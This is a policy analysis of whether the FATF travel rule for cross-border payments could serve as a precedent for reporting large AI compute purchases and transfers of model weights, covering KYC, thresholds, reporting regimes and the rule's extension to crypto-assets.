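# The FATF travel rule as a precedent for reporting cross-border transfers of AI model weights and large compute purchases

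## What is being compared, and what would make the travel rule a precedent?

The travel rule is an international standard against money laundering and terrorist financing. It requires banks and other payment firms to send the names and details of the payer and payee with cross-border transfers. When someone in Lyon sends 1,500 dollars to a cousin in Dakar, the sending bank must identify both people to the receiving bank, and the authorities must be able to obtain those details later.

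AI developers also move valuable things across borders. A company may rent several thousand specialized chips in another country for three months to train a model, or it may send the file containing a finished model to a foreign partner. Should the cloud provider renting out the chips, or the developer sending the file, have to identify the parties on each end and send that information with the transfer, as the bank does?

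Whether the travel rule is a precedent needs separate answers for large compute purchases and transfers of model weights. A computing cluster usually comes from a provider that a government can require to check its customers, but a file of model weights can pass from one computer to another without involving any such firm.

### Money laundering, FATF and the customer check

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from. UNODC, the United Nations office on drugs and crime, gives the example of a drug trafficker who buys a restaurant and mixes drug profits with its takings, so that all the income looks lawful. Transparency International's *Anti-Money Laundering* divides the process into three stages: placement, which separates the money from the crime; layering, which hides the trail; and integration, which returns the money to the criminal looking clean. Transfers matter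 most in layering, when a launderer can send money through accounts in several countries so that an investigator who starts from the last account cannot get back to the first. If each transfer carries the names of both parties, there is a record of every step.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Digital Watch's *Financial Action Task Force* lists 38 member countries and two member regional organizations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. The standards are 40 Recommendations, which FATF (2012) adopted in their present form in February 2012 and last amended in June 2026. By its own description, FATF sets standards and assesses countries against them. It does not investigate or take part in individual cases, and it cannot seize funds. More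 than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations, which take legal force through each jurisdiction's own laws.

FATF adopted the original version of the travel rule, Recommendation 16, in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Its purpose was to fight the financing of terrorism, according to *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule*, an explainer from the financial-inclusion group CGAP. FATF later extended the rule to firms that move crypto-assets for customers. In June 2025, it announced a revision that standardizes the details that must accompany payments above 1,000 dollars or euros and takes effect by the end of 2030 (FATF 2025).

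The travel rule depends on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, by which a firm establishes and verifies who its customer is, because a bank can only send a correct name if it has one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what KYC involves for American financial institutions. They must run a customer identification program, assess risks, scrutinize riskier customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts after opening them, and report suspicious activity to the government.

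They must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Without that step, a launderer could register a shell company, open an account in its name and pass every check on the company's papers. The US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim quote covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

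A bank can fully identify its customer, as the KYC check requires, and still break the travel rule by not sharing the data. Much writing on AI conflates the two requirements. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a paper on compliance records, explains that storing identity data does not satisfy the travel rule, because firms must also protect the data, screen it, and pass it on or make it available.

### What AI developers buy and send

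Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on machines they control and sell access to the model's answers.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations, and the total for a training run is a rough guide to how capable the resulting model will be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing power behind the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. Policy writers took an interest in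 compute because of this growth. A training run at the frontier now needs so much hardware that few organizations can carry one out, and those that can must get the hardware from suppliers.

The largest technology companies buy chips and run them in their own data centers. Many other AI developers rent from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which bill by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that owning the hardware was impractical for most developers. A developer can also rent from a reseller, which has leased the machines from someone else. The company that owns the chips may then know only the reseller's name and not the name of the party using the compute (the end user).

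These routes leave a government with very different amounts of control. Egan and Heim point out that once an exporter has shipped a chip, nobody can recall it or control what the buyer does with it, and that a buyer can combine individually harmless purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider, by contrast, sees how much each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any moment. Weights are like exported chips in that nobody can recall them or control their use once they have been transferred. Their theft is also harder to detect, because a stolen or smuggled chip is missing from somebody's inventory, while copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice.

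### Three senses of "precedent"

People who call financial regulation a precedent for AI can mean that it provides a legal basis, a design to copy, or evidence that such a design works. These claims are independent, and the travel rule supports each to a different degree.

The travel rule offers very little legal basis for reporting transfers of compute or model weights. FATF's remit covers money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and Recommendation 16 concerns payments and similar transfers of value. A government that wanted an equivalent for compute or weights would have to find the power elsewhere, probably in export-control law or a new statute. Under the existing rule, a developer that wires money abroad to pay for a cluster already sends its name with the payment. But that record shows only who paid, which may be a front company, and not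 who used the chips.

Legislators can copy the travel rule's design even if the rule has no legal link to AI. They can take its parts (identity data, firms that must check the data and pass it on, and a size threshold above which the full duty applies) and apply them to compute purchases and transfers of model weights. The travel rule is a good precedent in this sense if the features that make those parts work in banking also exist in the compute trade and in the movement of weights.

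Whether the travel rule works is a separate question from how easily it can be copied. The evidence has to come from the rule's record, including whether it has helped to catch or deter anyone, what it has cost, and how easily people get around it. Its record with crypto-assets is especially useful because holders can send them directly to one another without a bank, much as someone can send a file.

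The AI literature tends to switch between these senses. Al Ramiah and colleagues call KYC for compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". This is a claim about evidence, but the only evidence they offer of that success is the existence of large fines. They then cite a US Commerce Department proposal to make cloud providers vet foreign users as "a strong precedent". The proposal shows that the department believed it had the authority to act, but not that the vetting would stop anyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly cites a "functional precedent" in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order on AI that is no longer in force.

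These examples show that AI policy writers have borrowed the KYC check from banking regulation more often than the travel rule. Egan and Heim based their proposal for compute providers on KYC, and Al Ramiah and colleagues included it as one of several tools for a global pause on large training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, cites FATF's Recommendations. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy.

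The preference for KYC matters because a KYC check leaves a record only at the firm that runs it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work across other providers or countries. In banking, the travel rule requires firms to share identity data about transfers between them. A similar rule for compute would solve only part of the problem. If compute passes from an owner to a reseller to a developer, identity data can pass back along the same chain and expose a front company. But if a developer opens accounts with four providers at once, no transfer connects the four, so the rule would give none of them a reason to learn about the others.

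### Five conditions for the design to carry over

In banking, the travel rule relies on features of the payment system that predate it and are therefore easy to overlook. Each end of a transfer has a regulated intermediary that can recognize a transfer when it handles one. A threshold roughly separates dangerous transfers from ordinary ones. Firms can verify identity. Those who do not comply with the rule face a penalty. Compute purchases and weight transfers each have to meet these conditions separately.

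An intermediary is a regulated firm that carries a transfer for others and can be made to check and pass on identity data. A normal bank payment has at least two, one for the payer and one for the payee. Cloud providers could plausibly serve as intermediaries for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, summarizes earlier work that describes them as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. But a direct rental of compute involves only one such firm, so there is no second institution to inform, and a KYC check does everything a travel rule could do. A second firm is involved when a reseller sits between the provider and the end user, or when chips change hands on their way to a data center. Transfers of weights may involve no intermediary at all. *Beyond Training* reports an argument by Alexander that highly capable open-weight models make control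 through a few cloud providers partly obsolete, since people can run such models in many other places. The review itself reads the literature as showing that governing through intermediaries is necessary but not sufficient.

A bank necessarily knows when it is making a payment. A cloud provider can measure how much compute a customer uses almost as easily, since it bills by the chip-hour and, as Egan and Heim point out, can convert chip-hours into total operations without looking at the customer's code or data. Telling what the compute is for is harder, because training a large model and running one for many users both take a great deal of compute, and some providers sell "confidential" services designed so that they cannot see what the customer is doing. Transfers of weights are harder still to recognize, because a company that carries internet traffic has no ready way to tell an encrypted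 weights file from any other large encrypted file.

The threshold is crude even for money, since a terrorist attack may cost little and a house costs a lot, but it keeps the full duty off the smallest payments. For compute, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that regulatory proposals use 10²⁵ operations to trigger closer scrutiny of a training run. Any such number becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. It also misses some dangers entirely. Egan and Heim acknowledge that specialized models that don't need massive compute already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. People can also stay under a published threshold deliberately. When US banks had to report transactions above 10,000 dollars in a day, customers began splitting their transactions across days and accounts. Model weights don't even have an agreed unit in which to set a threshold,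 and file size is a poor guide to what a model can do.

Verified identity is the condition for which AI can borrow most directly from finance. Egan and Heim expect that customers of compute providers would already have the necessary papers, having given them to their banks, and that providers could check them against the same government registers. Shell companies would cause providers the same trouble they cause banks. An AI rule would also have to rely on the customer's own statement of who will use the compute and for what, which Egan and Heim concede is difficult to verify. For weights, the identity data describe only the first recipient and may be out of date once the weights are copied again.

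According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main anti-laundering law, between 1972 and 1985, and few institutions complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 brought a sharp rise in reports, along with more evasion by customers. Penalties have grown since then; Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a $1.3 billion Treasury fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks. But American regulators can only penalize banks within their reach. For firms elsewhere, the system depends on other governments and on FATF, which publicly lists countries with weak safeguards and calls on its members to treat business from them with extra care. A cloud provider in a country that doesn't require identity data risks nothing by ignoring it, unless someone can deny the provider chips or customers. Regulators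 have even less leverage over a private person with a copy of the weights, who has no license they could revoke.

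## How does the travel rule attach identity to a payment?

To send money abroad, a bank messages another bank and asks it to credit someone's account. The travel rule requires this message to include details of the originator (the party ordering the transfer) and the beneficiary (the party who is meant to receive it). The banks settle what they owe each other separately, often by netting many payments into one, and the settlement payment doesn't need to include customer names.

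The duty attaches to the message, so it can cover a hawala broker, who takes cash in one city and asks a partner in another to pay out the same sum without sending any money. FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, which explains the revised rule, treats such brokers as payment firms. Each customer's instruction must carry the required details even if the two brokers later offset most of their debts to each other.

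### From a US regulation to an international standard

The United States had a travel rule before FATF did. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, issued it in 1995, and it took effect in 1996. It applied to transfers of $3,000 or more, which is still the threshold according to a law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025). US regulators proposed a lower threshold for cross-border transfers but later withdrew the proposal.

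FATF first issued its version of the travel rule in October 2001 as Special Recommendation VII, one of a set on terrorist financing. It covered wire transfers and required details of the payer only. In 2012 FATF merged the special recommendations into its main list. This one became Recommendation 16, and FATF extended it to require details of the payee as well.

By the 2020s the 2012 text no longer fitted the way people paid. It assumed that the customer's bank would start the payment, but payment apps and processors now often take the customer's instruction themselves, and FATF found that the bank behind them may no longer see the whole payment chain. A cross-border payment can also split into several payments that each look domestic. Fraud had also become the main source of money to launder, and 156 jurisdictions, 90 percent of those FATF has assessed, name it as a major laundering risk.

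The June 2025 revision responds to both problems. It replaces "wire transfers" with "payments or value transfers", so the duty depends on the activity rather than the type of firm. It defines the start of the payment chain as the firm that receives the customer's instruction, and adds combating fraud to the rule's stated purposes. It also gives firms less choice about which details to send. Under the old text, a bank could identify the payer by a national identity number or its own customer number instead of an address. Mayer Brown notes that neither number is still among the minimum details.

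Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply these changes. CGAP calls the long lead time a notable departure, since FATF's changes normally take effect at once. The delay is partly technical. The revised rule asks only for date of birth, because place of birth is harder to verify in some countries, but ISO 20022, the message format that many payment systems are adopting, has a single field for both. The format has to change before banks everywhere can comply.

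FATF opened a consultation on the draft guidance on 24 June 2026. It closed the consultation on 21 August and had earlier promised final guidance for late 2026 (FATF, 2026). It is unclear whether FATF has adopted the text since then, so details may still change. Either way, the guidance will not be binding, since it only explains the Recommendation and its interpretive note. FATF has already settled how it will grade countries on the revised rule, and published that part of its assessment method in October 2025 (FATF, 2025).

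### One remittance, three banks

In the example of the 1,500 dollars sent from Lyon to a cousin in Dakar, we assume that France and Senegal both apply the revised rule. The sender has an account at a French bank, and the cousin has one at a Senegalese bank. The banks have no direct relationship, so an intermediary bank carries the payment message between them.

The bank in Lyon collects the sender's name, account number, address and date of birth. It also asks for the cousin's name, account number, and country and town of residence. It puts all of this in the message.

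Before sending it, the bank must verify the sender's details, but not the cousin's. CGAP's summary of the revision makes this unclear by stating that the data on both parties must be verified. Under FATF's draft, each bank is responsible for verifying its own customer, so the bank in Dakar checks the cousin's details.

The bank in Lyon can verify an existing customer's details against its own file, even one that is years old, without any new investigation. The details must match the file and have a valid format, and the bank must reasonably believe the file is accurate. A customer without an account has to prove the same details each time, at least for transfers above the threshold.

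Addresses cause the most trouble. FATF (2026) asked consultation respondents how feasible it is to verify an address from independent sources, which suggests that FATF is unsure. In places without postal addresses, the draft accepts a country and town, and a bank may work from a description such as "the yellow house next to the market" if someone with local knowledge can tie it to a particular town. Similarly, a year of birth is enough for people whose papers don't give a full date.

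If the sender knows the cousin's name but not the account number or town, the bank must hold the transfer until the sender supplies them, and refuse it if the sender can't. The pre-2025 text of the rule, reproduced in *Recommendation 16* from CFATF (FATF's Caribbean counterpart), already barred the sending bank from executing a transfer that did not comply. The bank in Lyon keeps both parties' details for at least five years.

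The intermediary bank has no relationship with either cousin. Its main duty is to pass on all the information it received, unaltered. It must also take reasonable steps to notice missing fields, for example by using software that flags them or by sampling past payments. FATF does not ask it to find out whether the contents of a field are true, so a false address that looks like an address will get through.

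When the intermediary finds incomplete information, it has more discretion than the bank in Lyon had. It may let the payment through if an old computer system has cut a long name short, or hold the payment and ask that bank for the missing details. If the same bank keeps sending incomplete messages without explanation, the intermediary may reject them and consider whether the pattern suggests money laundering. FATF does not want intermediaries to reject every incomplete message automatically.

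Sometimes the last leg of a payment runs through a domestic system that cannot carry all the identity fields. The intermediary must then keep everything it received for at least five years. The payee's bank never gets the missing details, so an investigator has to work out which bank holds them.

The bank in Dakar must verify the cousin's identity from reliable, independent evidence, unless it has already done so, and keep the result for at least five years. It also checks for missing fields and has the same choice between executing, holding and rejecting the payment. It may do some of this checking after the cousin has received the money.

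The 2025 revision also requires the bank in Dakar to carry out an alignment check, which tests whether the payment is reaching the person the sender intended. For instance, a fraudster might have sent the sender the cousin's name with the fraudster's own account number. The bank can compare the name and number with its records, continuously monitor its accounts for signs of misdirected payments, or use a service that matches the details before the payment leaves. An alignment check does not count as verifying identity, because it can show that an account belongs to someone with the right name but not that the person is who the bank believes.

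Banks also use the names in payment messages to look for people and companies under sanctions, whose money they must freeze. Many banks had read Recommendation 16 as requiring them to screen each payment as it passed, but the revision makes clear that it does not. FATF gives the example of instant payments in the European Union, where banks check their customers against the sanctions lists at least once a day instead of screening each payment.

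### Smaller sums, companies and cards

If the sender had sent 900 dollars, the message would have needed only the two names and account numbers, and the bank in Lyon would have had to verify them only if it suspected a crime. If there is no account, a reference number that leads back to the full record replaces the account number. The table lists the fields for people and companies under the revised rule.

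| Party | Below 1,000 dollars or euros | At or above 1,000 dollars or euros |
|---|---|---|
| Person sending | Name and account number | Also address and date of birth; the sending bank verifies all of it |
| Person receiving | Name and account number | Also country and town |
| Company sending | Name and account number | Also address and, if one exists, an official identifier; the sending bank verifies all of it |
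| Company receiving | Name and account number | Also country and town and, if one exists, an official identifier |

The 1,000 threshold is a maximum, and a country may choose a lower one or none. FATF warns that differing thresholds cause problems for cross-border payments. If one country sets its threshold at 500 dollars and its neighbor sets 1,000, a 700-dollar payment from the neighbor may arrive with fewer details than the first country requires, and someone then has to delay or reject it. FATF advises firms in that position to follow the stricter rule. It has also deleted a sentence that allowed countries to demand full details on small incoming payments, because it thought the sentence encouraged excessive checks.

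The US threshold of 3,000 dollars is three times FATF's ceiling, so a transfer of 1,500 dollars from Chicago would fall outside the American travel rule. FATF adopted its own version 25 years ago, but its standards bind only through national law, so even a founding member like the United States can leave a gap for decades.

An identifier helps distinguish one company from another, as a date of birth does for people. A bank can use a Legal Entity Identifier, an official number from a national register, such as a tax number, or a business identifier code, which few organizations have. FATF prefers the Legal Entity Identifier because its reference data is in a public database and has the same form everywhere. But a bank may not reject a payment just because an organization has no identifier, since many clubs and community groups have none.

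None of these fields records the beneficial owner. A shell company with a tax number and an office address can fill in every field truthfully. The bank that opened its account should know who owns the company, and an investigator can ask that bank, but the other banks in the chain see only the company. To expose a front company buying for somebody else, the drafters of a rule modeled on this one would have to add a field for the owner.

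Purchases of goods or services with a credit, debit or prepaid card carry far less identifying information. Only the card number has to accompany the payment, whatever the amount and even across a border. The names and locations of the card issuer and the firm that serves the merchant must be available on request. The cardholder's identity stays with the issuer. The issuer of a prepaid card may not know who holds it, because firms sometimes sell these cards without checking the buyer's identity and holders can pass them on.

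This exemption applies only if the merchant has a contract to accept cards and the firm that granted the contract checked the merchant first. The full rule applies if the card funds a payment to another person or tops up a digital wallet from which the holder can pay other people, but not if it tops up a travel card that works only on buses. A developer who rents computing power with a company card is buying a service from a merchant, so even a very large payment would reach the provider's bank with little more than a card number.

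### Keeping the real parties in view

A payment message can be complete and still mislead about where the money is going. Some firms issue virtual account numbers, which look like ordinary account numbers but redirect money to a different account. These have legitimate uses, such as letting a merchant give each buyer a separate number to see at once which invoice a payment settles. But the sending bank usually cannot tell a virtual number from a real one, and the account behind it may be at another bank in another country, so a payment that looks domestic may be going abroad.

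The revised rule allows virtual account numbers but requires the payment message to let every bank and authority identify which institution holds each party's account, and in which country. FATF puts most of the work on the firm that issues the numbers, because only that firm knows they are virtual. The issuer should find out who uses each number and monitor payments to each one separately. Germany has gone further by requiring banks to record in a database every virtual number they issue to other payment firms, along with the end customer's name.

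A similar problem arises when an agent collects money for someone else. If a buyer pays an online marketplace that will pass the money to a seller, the marketplace is formally the payee. ISO 20022 has a field for the "ultimate creditor", the party on whose behalf the payee acts, and FATF suggests naming the seller there. The "ultimate debtor" field is for the party on whose behalf the payer acts. These two fields are the closest the payment system has to what a compute rule would need when a reseller operates between a cloud provider and the end user. They work only if the agent discloses whom it acts for, because no other firm in the chain can fill them in.

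The revision also adds a requirement for payments made through a firm where the sender has no account. Suppose the sender in Lyon had used a money-transfer company and told it to draw the 1,500 dollars from the French bank. The message would otherwise identify only the transfer company, which may know little about an occasional customer. The company must therefore include the number of the account that funded the payment and the name of the bank that holds it. An investigator in Dakar can then go straight to the bank, which has the full customer file. The requirement also applies below the threshold, but not to customers who pay in cash.

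The details don't always have to travel inside the payment message. For domestic payments, which here include those within the European Economic Area, the message may carry just the payer's account number if the bank can supply the rest within three business days of a request. Crypto-asset firms may send the details through a separate channel. FATF (2026) also asked for views on a newer arrangement, in which the operator of a payment system stores the identity data and the message carries only a reference to it, and on how banks would then screen payments and spot suspicious ones. Under this arrangement, fewer firms would hold copies of people's addresses and dates of birth, but everyone's details would be in one place.

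### Travelling data, reports and licenses

By the time the cousin in Dakar has the money, three banks have handled the sender's and recipient's details, but no government has received them. The travel rule requires firms to pass identity data to each other and keep it, so that authorities can get it when they have a reason to ask. The text that CFATF reproduces lets law enforcement compel firms to hand over the data immediately. But an investigator must first know of a suspect or an account, and know which bank to approach. If that bank is in another country, the request will usually have to go through the authorities there.

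Other rules require firms to send data to the government without waiting for a request. The most widespread is the requirement to file suspicious transaction reports. FATF's standards require every country to make financial firms file one promptly when they suspect that money comes from crime or will finance terrorism. The reports go to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that analyzes them and passes leads to investigators. FATF sets no minimum amount. A bank handling the 1,500 dollars would file a report only if it found something odd, such as a sender who makes identical transfers to 30 people and describes each as a cousin.

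The travel rule helps banks report suspicious payments, because a bank can judge a payment better when it can see both parties. Often each bank knows only its own side well. FATF requires a money-transfer company that handles both sides of a payment to consider what it knows from both and, if the payment is suspicious, to file a report in any country the payment affects.

Australia's anti-money-laundering law of 2006 requires firms to report every instruction to transfer money into or out of the country to the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC, whatever the amount and whether or not it looks suspicious. If the sender lived in Sydney instead of Lyon, AUSTRAC would receive a record of the 1,500 dollars with the names of both cousins. Canada has a similar system for large sums only. Firms must report international electronic transfers of 10,000 Canadian dollars or more to the agency FINTRAC,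 so the same remittance from Montreal would go unreported. Firms must also add together smaller transfers that reach the threshold within 24 hours.

The volumes in the table are rounded and come from different years, so they are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. For suspicious transaction reports, the table uses the figure from the United States, which calls them suspicious activity reports.

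| Rule | Threshold | When the data must arrive | Yearly volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel rule | 1,000 dollars or euros for full details | With the payment, at the next firm | No central count, since no agency collects the data |
| US suspicious activity reports | 5,000 dollars for banks | 30 days after the bank detects the activity, or 60 if it has no suspect | About 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023 |
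| Australian transfer reports | None | 10 business days | More than 100 million |
| Canadian transfer reports | 10,000 Canadian dollars | 5 working days | Around 20 million in about 2020 |

Australia has less than a tenth of the United States' population but collects more than 20 times as many transfer reports as the United States collects suspicious activity reports. Nearly all of these transfer reports must concern lawful payments, but they let an analyst at AUSTRAC search for a name across every bank in the country and find transfers that no bank thought suspicious. The travel rule doesn't allow such a search, because each firm holds records only of the payments that passed through it. If someone spreads transfers over six banks, no single bank can see the whole pattern.

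For AI, who receives the information may matter more than which fields it contains. Australian-style reports to one agency could reveal a developer who rents from four providers at once, provided the developer uses the same name each time. A travel rule would miss that developer. The agency would have far fewer records to search than AUSTRAC does, since large compute purchases are much rarer than payments abroad. But governments would have to accept a central file of who is buying computing power and how much, which customers would consider commercially sensitive.

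Reports have the same weakness as travelling data in that they let the transfer go ahead. An Australian firm may file its report ten business days after it sends the instruction, when the payee may already have spent the money. An American bank may take a month or two to file. The travel rule does make banks stop some payments, but only because information is missing. A payment goes through if every field is filled in, no name is on a sanctions list and nobody at the banks is suspicious.

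With a license requirement, unlike a reporting rule, nothing can move until the government agrees. Under American sanctions law, a bank or its customer must apply to the Treasury and wait for an answer before making a payment that would otherwise be forbidden. Similarly, a company that wants to ship a controlled chip to certain countries must first apply to the Commerce Department, naming the buyer and the end user. The difference is greatest when officials are slow or short of staff. A payment goes through even if nobody at AUSTRAC reads the report, but chips stay in the warehouse until someone approves the license. The wait makes licensing much more expensive for honest traders, and no country could license 100 million payments a year. A court can sometimes freeze money after it has crossed a border, as long as it is still in a bank, so requiring permission first matters most for things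 that nobody can recall, such as model weights.

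## What happened when the rule was extended to crypto-assets?

Sending a crypto-asset such as bitcoin is the nearest thing in finance to sending data. Each asset is an entry in a shared database, and whoever holds the entry's secret key can transfer the asset to anyone in the world without a bank. FATF brought crypto-assets under its standards in October 2018 by amending Recommendation 15, on new technology. In June 2019 it adopted an interpretive note that applied the travel rule to crypto-asset firms, the exchanges and custodians that hold and move these assets for customers.

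Crypto-asset firms have to obtain, keep and send much the same details as banks. Banks already had a message that could carry the details and a code that identified the receiving institution, but crypto-asset firms had neither.

### A transfer with no names in it

Suppose the sender in Lyon buys 1,500 dollars' worth of a crypto-asset at a French exchange and asks it to send the asset to the cousin in Dakar. The cousin has supplied an address, a long string of letters and digits. The exchange signs a transaction with its key and broadcasts it to a network of computers, which check the signature and add the transaction to the blockchain, a public record of every transfer. The asset usually reaches the cousin's address within minutes.

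The transaction contains addresses and an amount but no names. Adding the names would expose both cousins, because a public blockchain is permanent and anyone can read it. The exchange therefore has to send the identity data over a separate, private channel to whichever firm holds the receiving cousin's account.

Because the asset and the data travel by separate routes, the asset can arrive without the data. A bank in Dakar can reject an incomplete payment message, which leaves the money where it was, but an exchange there can't stop a blockchain transfer from reaching its address. Its only options are to refuse to credit the cousin's account or to send the asset back. Returning it is awkward because exchanges pool their customers' assets, so the French exchange may not be able to tell whose money has come back.

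Before it can send any data, the French exchange must find out whether another exchange or the cousin alone controls the cousin's address. FATF acknowledged in its 2021 guidance that it knew of no proven technical method for identifying the firm behind an address in every case. In practice, an exchange asks its customer, who may not know or may lie. The exchange may check the answer with a blockchain analysis company that keeps lists of known firms' addresses. It can then ask the firm to confirm that it controls the address.

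The sending firm must also decide whether the other firm is fit to receive the data. A customer's name, home address and crypto-asset balance movements would be very useful to a thief, who could easily set up a website that looks like an exchange. Banks have the same concern in principle, but they deal with licensed institutions that they can look up in a register. In 2019 most countries had no such register for crypto-asset firms.

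The industry published a common data format in 2020, and several groups of firms built networks to carry it, but each network worked only between firms that had joined it. When South Korea's travel rule took effect in March 2022, the country's largest exchange used one system and its main rivals used another. The two systems could not exchange messages for about the first month, even though all of these firms were subject to the same law and regulator.

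### When only one side had the rule

Even an exchange that was able to comply with the travel rule could have a counterpart with no duty to respond. When FATF surveyed governments in 2022, only 29 of the 98 that replied had passed a travel rule for crypto-asset firms, and 11 had begun to enforce it. The rule took effect at different times in different places, which FATF calls the "sunrise issue".

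A compliant exchange had three main options for handling transfers to firms in countries without the rule, and each had a drawback. It could refuse the transfers and lose the customers who wanted to make them. It could allow them only when the customer owned the account at both ends, a precaution suggested in FATF's 2021 guidance. Or it could collect and keep the details the rule required and make the transfer anyway.

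The United Kingdom's financial regulator chose something close to the last option when the British rule took effect in September 2023. A British firm sending assets to a country without the rule had to find out whether the receiving firm could accept the data. If it could not, the sending firm still had to collect, verify and store the data before making the transfer. When assets arrived without the data, the British firm receiving them had to weigh the risk before releasing them to its customer.

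This kept trade going, but when the receiving firm could not accept the data, the travel rule amounted to little more than a KYC check by the British firm.

The uneven start also gave firms an incentive to stay outside the rule. FATF (2026), in its seventh update on how countries apply its crypto-asset standards, describes offshore firms that serve customers in countries where they have no license. Some tell customers to hide their location with a virtual private network or to give false information. Because these offshore firms spend less on compliance, they can charge less than firms that follow the rules.

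Some of these firms depend on the licensed exchanges they undercut. An offshore firm may open an account at a licensed exchange, pose as an ordinary retail customer, and run its own customers' trades through the account. The exchange then has a complete file on the account holder but no information about the many people trading through the account. FATF found such accounts handling illicit transactions far larger than retail customers normally make, although they were a small part of the host exchange's business.

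Governments can reach an offshore firm by basing their rules on where it sells instead of where it has its office. In the 2026 survey, 39 of the 114 jurisdictions with licensing rules applied them both to local firms and to some firms based elsewhere. When firms have ignored the rules, authorities have published warnings, had the firms' apps removed from app stores, restricted their access to local banks, and brought criminal charges. Most of these measures work because the firm needs something inside the country, such as customers who find it through an app store or a bank that will turn crypto-assets into cash.

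### Wallets with no firm behind them

People can also hold crypto-assets without a firm. In a self-hosted wallet, which FATF calls an unhosted wallet, the owner keeps the secret key on a phone, a computer or a small dedicated device. If the cousin in Dakar uses one, the French exchange has no firm to send the identity data to, but it can still ask its own customer who the recipient is and record the answer.

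If both cousins have self-hosted wallets, no firm takes part and nobody has to record the transfer. No regulated firm is responsible for reporting it if it is suspicious, either, which is why FATF calls this a structural gap. The blockchain shows the transfer only as a payment between two addresses. A launderer can pass assets through a long series of self-hosted wallets before they reach an exchange, much as a person can copy model weights from one computer to another.

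Neither the EU nor the United States applies the travel rule to transfers between two self-hosted wallets, but they impose different requirements on firms for transfers to or from such wallets.

The EU's Regulation 2023/1113, which has applied since 30 December 2024, covers crypto-asset transfers of any size that involve a firm. When a customer sends assets to a self-hosted wallet or receives them from one, the firm must collect details of both parties. Above 1,000 euros, it must also assess whether the wallet belongs to its customer. The customer might show ownership by signing a message with the wallet's key or by sending a tiny amount the firm specifies. If the wallet belongs to someone else, the firm must take further steps in proportion to the risk, which may include verifying that person's identity.

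The United States acted earlier but requires less. In May 2019, a month before FATF adopted its note, FinCEN stated that the American travel rule already applied to crypto-asset firms. The rule requires a firm to send data only to other financial institutions, so the firm does not have to send any when a customer transfers to a self-hosted wallet. It must record its own customer's order if the transfer is 3,000 dollars or more, but it has no general duty to find out who controls the wallet. In December 2020, FinCEN proposed requiring firms to report transfers above 10,000 dollars to or from self-hosted wallets, and to record the other party's name and address for transfers above 3,000 dollars. It received thousands of comments and did not adopt the proposal.

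When a customer moves 2,000 dollars to a self-hosted wallet, a French exchange has to verify who controls the wallet, but an American exchange doesn't have to ask. The French check covers only that first transfer. After proving control of the wallet, the customer can send everything to someone else a minute later, and neither legal system requires anyone to record that second transfer.

FATF tried to measure how much money moves between self-hosted wallets but could not give a definitive figure, because data from different analytics companies varied so widely. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such transfers in 2026, 58 called it high, yet only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess market data on them. Without a figure, nobody can say whether the travel rule covers most crypto-asset transfers by value or has pushed a large share of them to self-hosted wallets, where they go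 unreported.

### Stablecoins and platforms that claim to have no owner

Because no firm manages self-hosted wallets, regulators have looked for somebody else who can intervene. For stablecoins, which are crypto-assets meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, the obvious candidate is the issuer, normally a company. Many issuers have kept the technical ability to freeze their coins in any wallet, including a self-hosted one.

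In its statement on the July update, FATF (2026) reported that most of the illicit activity identified on blockchains now involves stablecoins. According to the update itself, the Islamic State and Al-Qaeda increasingly prefer stablecoins to bitcoin, and split their funds into small amounts that pass through several addresses.

Freezing has stopped some of this money, but a determined group can respond by issuing its own stablecoin. One stablecoin issuer froze more than 29 million dollars in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial conglomerate, which the update's references identify as Huione. The conglomerate then launched a dollar stablecoin and marketed it as impossible to freeze. According to FATF, the conglomerate laundered at least 4 billion dollars between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least 37 million from North Korean cyber thefts.

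Cambodia told FATF in 2026 that it had not passed a travel rule for crypto-asset firms. A rule probably would not have made much difference here, since the firm that would have had to comply was doing the laundering. Only a regulator willing to close the firm, or foreign banks and exchanges willing to cut it off, could have done much to stop the laundering.

The rule is even harder to apply to decentralized finance, or DeFi. A DeFi platform is a set of programs on a blockchain through which people can trade, lend or borrow crypto-assets without handing them to a company. If nobody runs the platform, there is nobody to collect identity data. FATF said in a report on 21 July 2026 that its standards apply whenever an identifiable person has "control or sufficient influence" over a platform, whatever the platform is called (summarized by PYMNTS in *FATF Warns 'DeFi' Label Is Leaving Centralized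 Platforms Outside AML Rules*, 2026).

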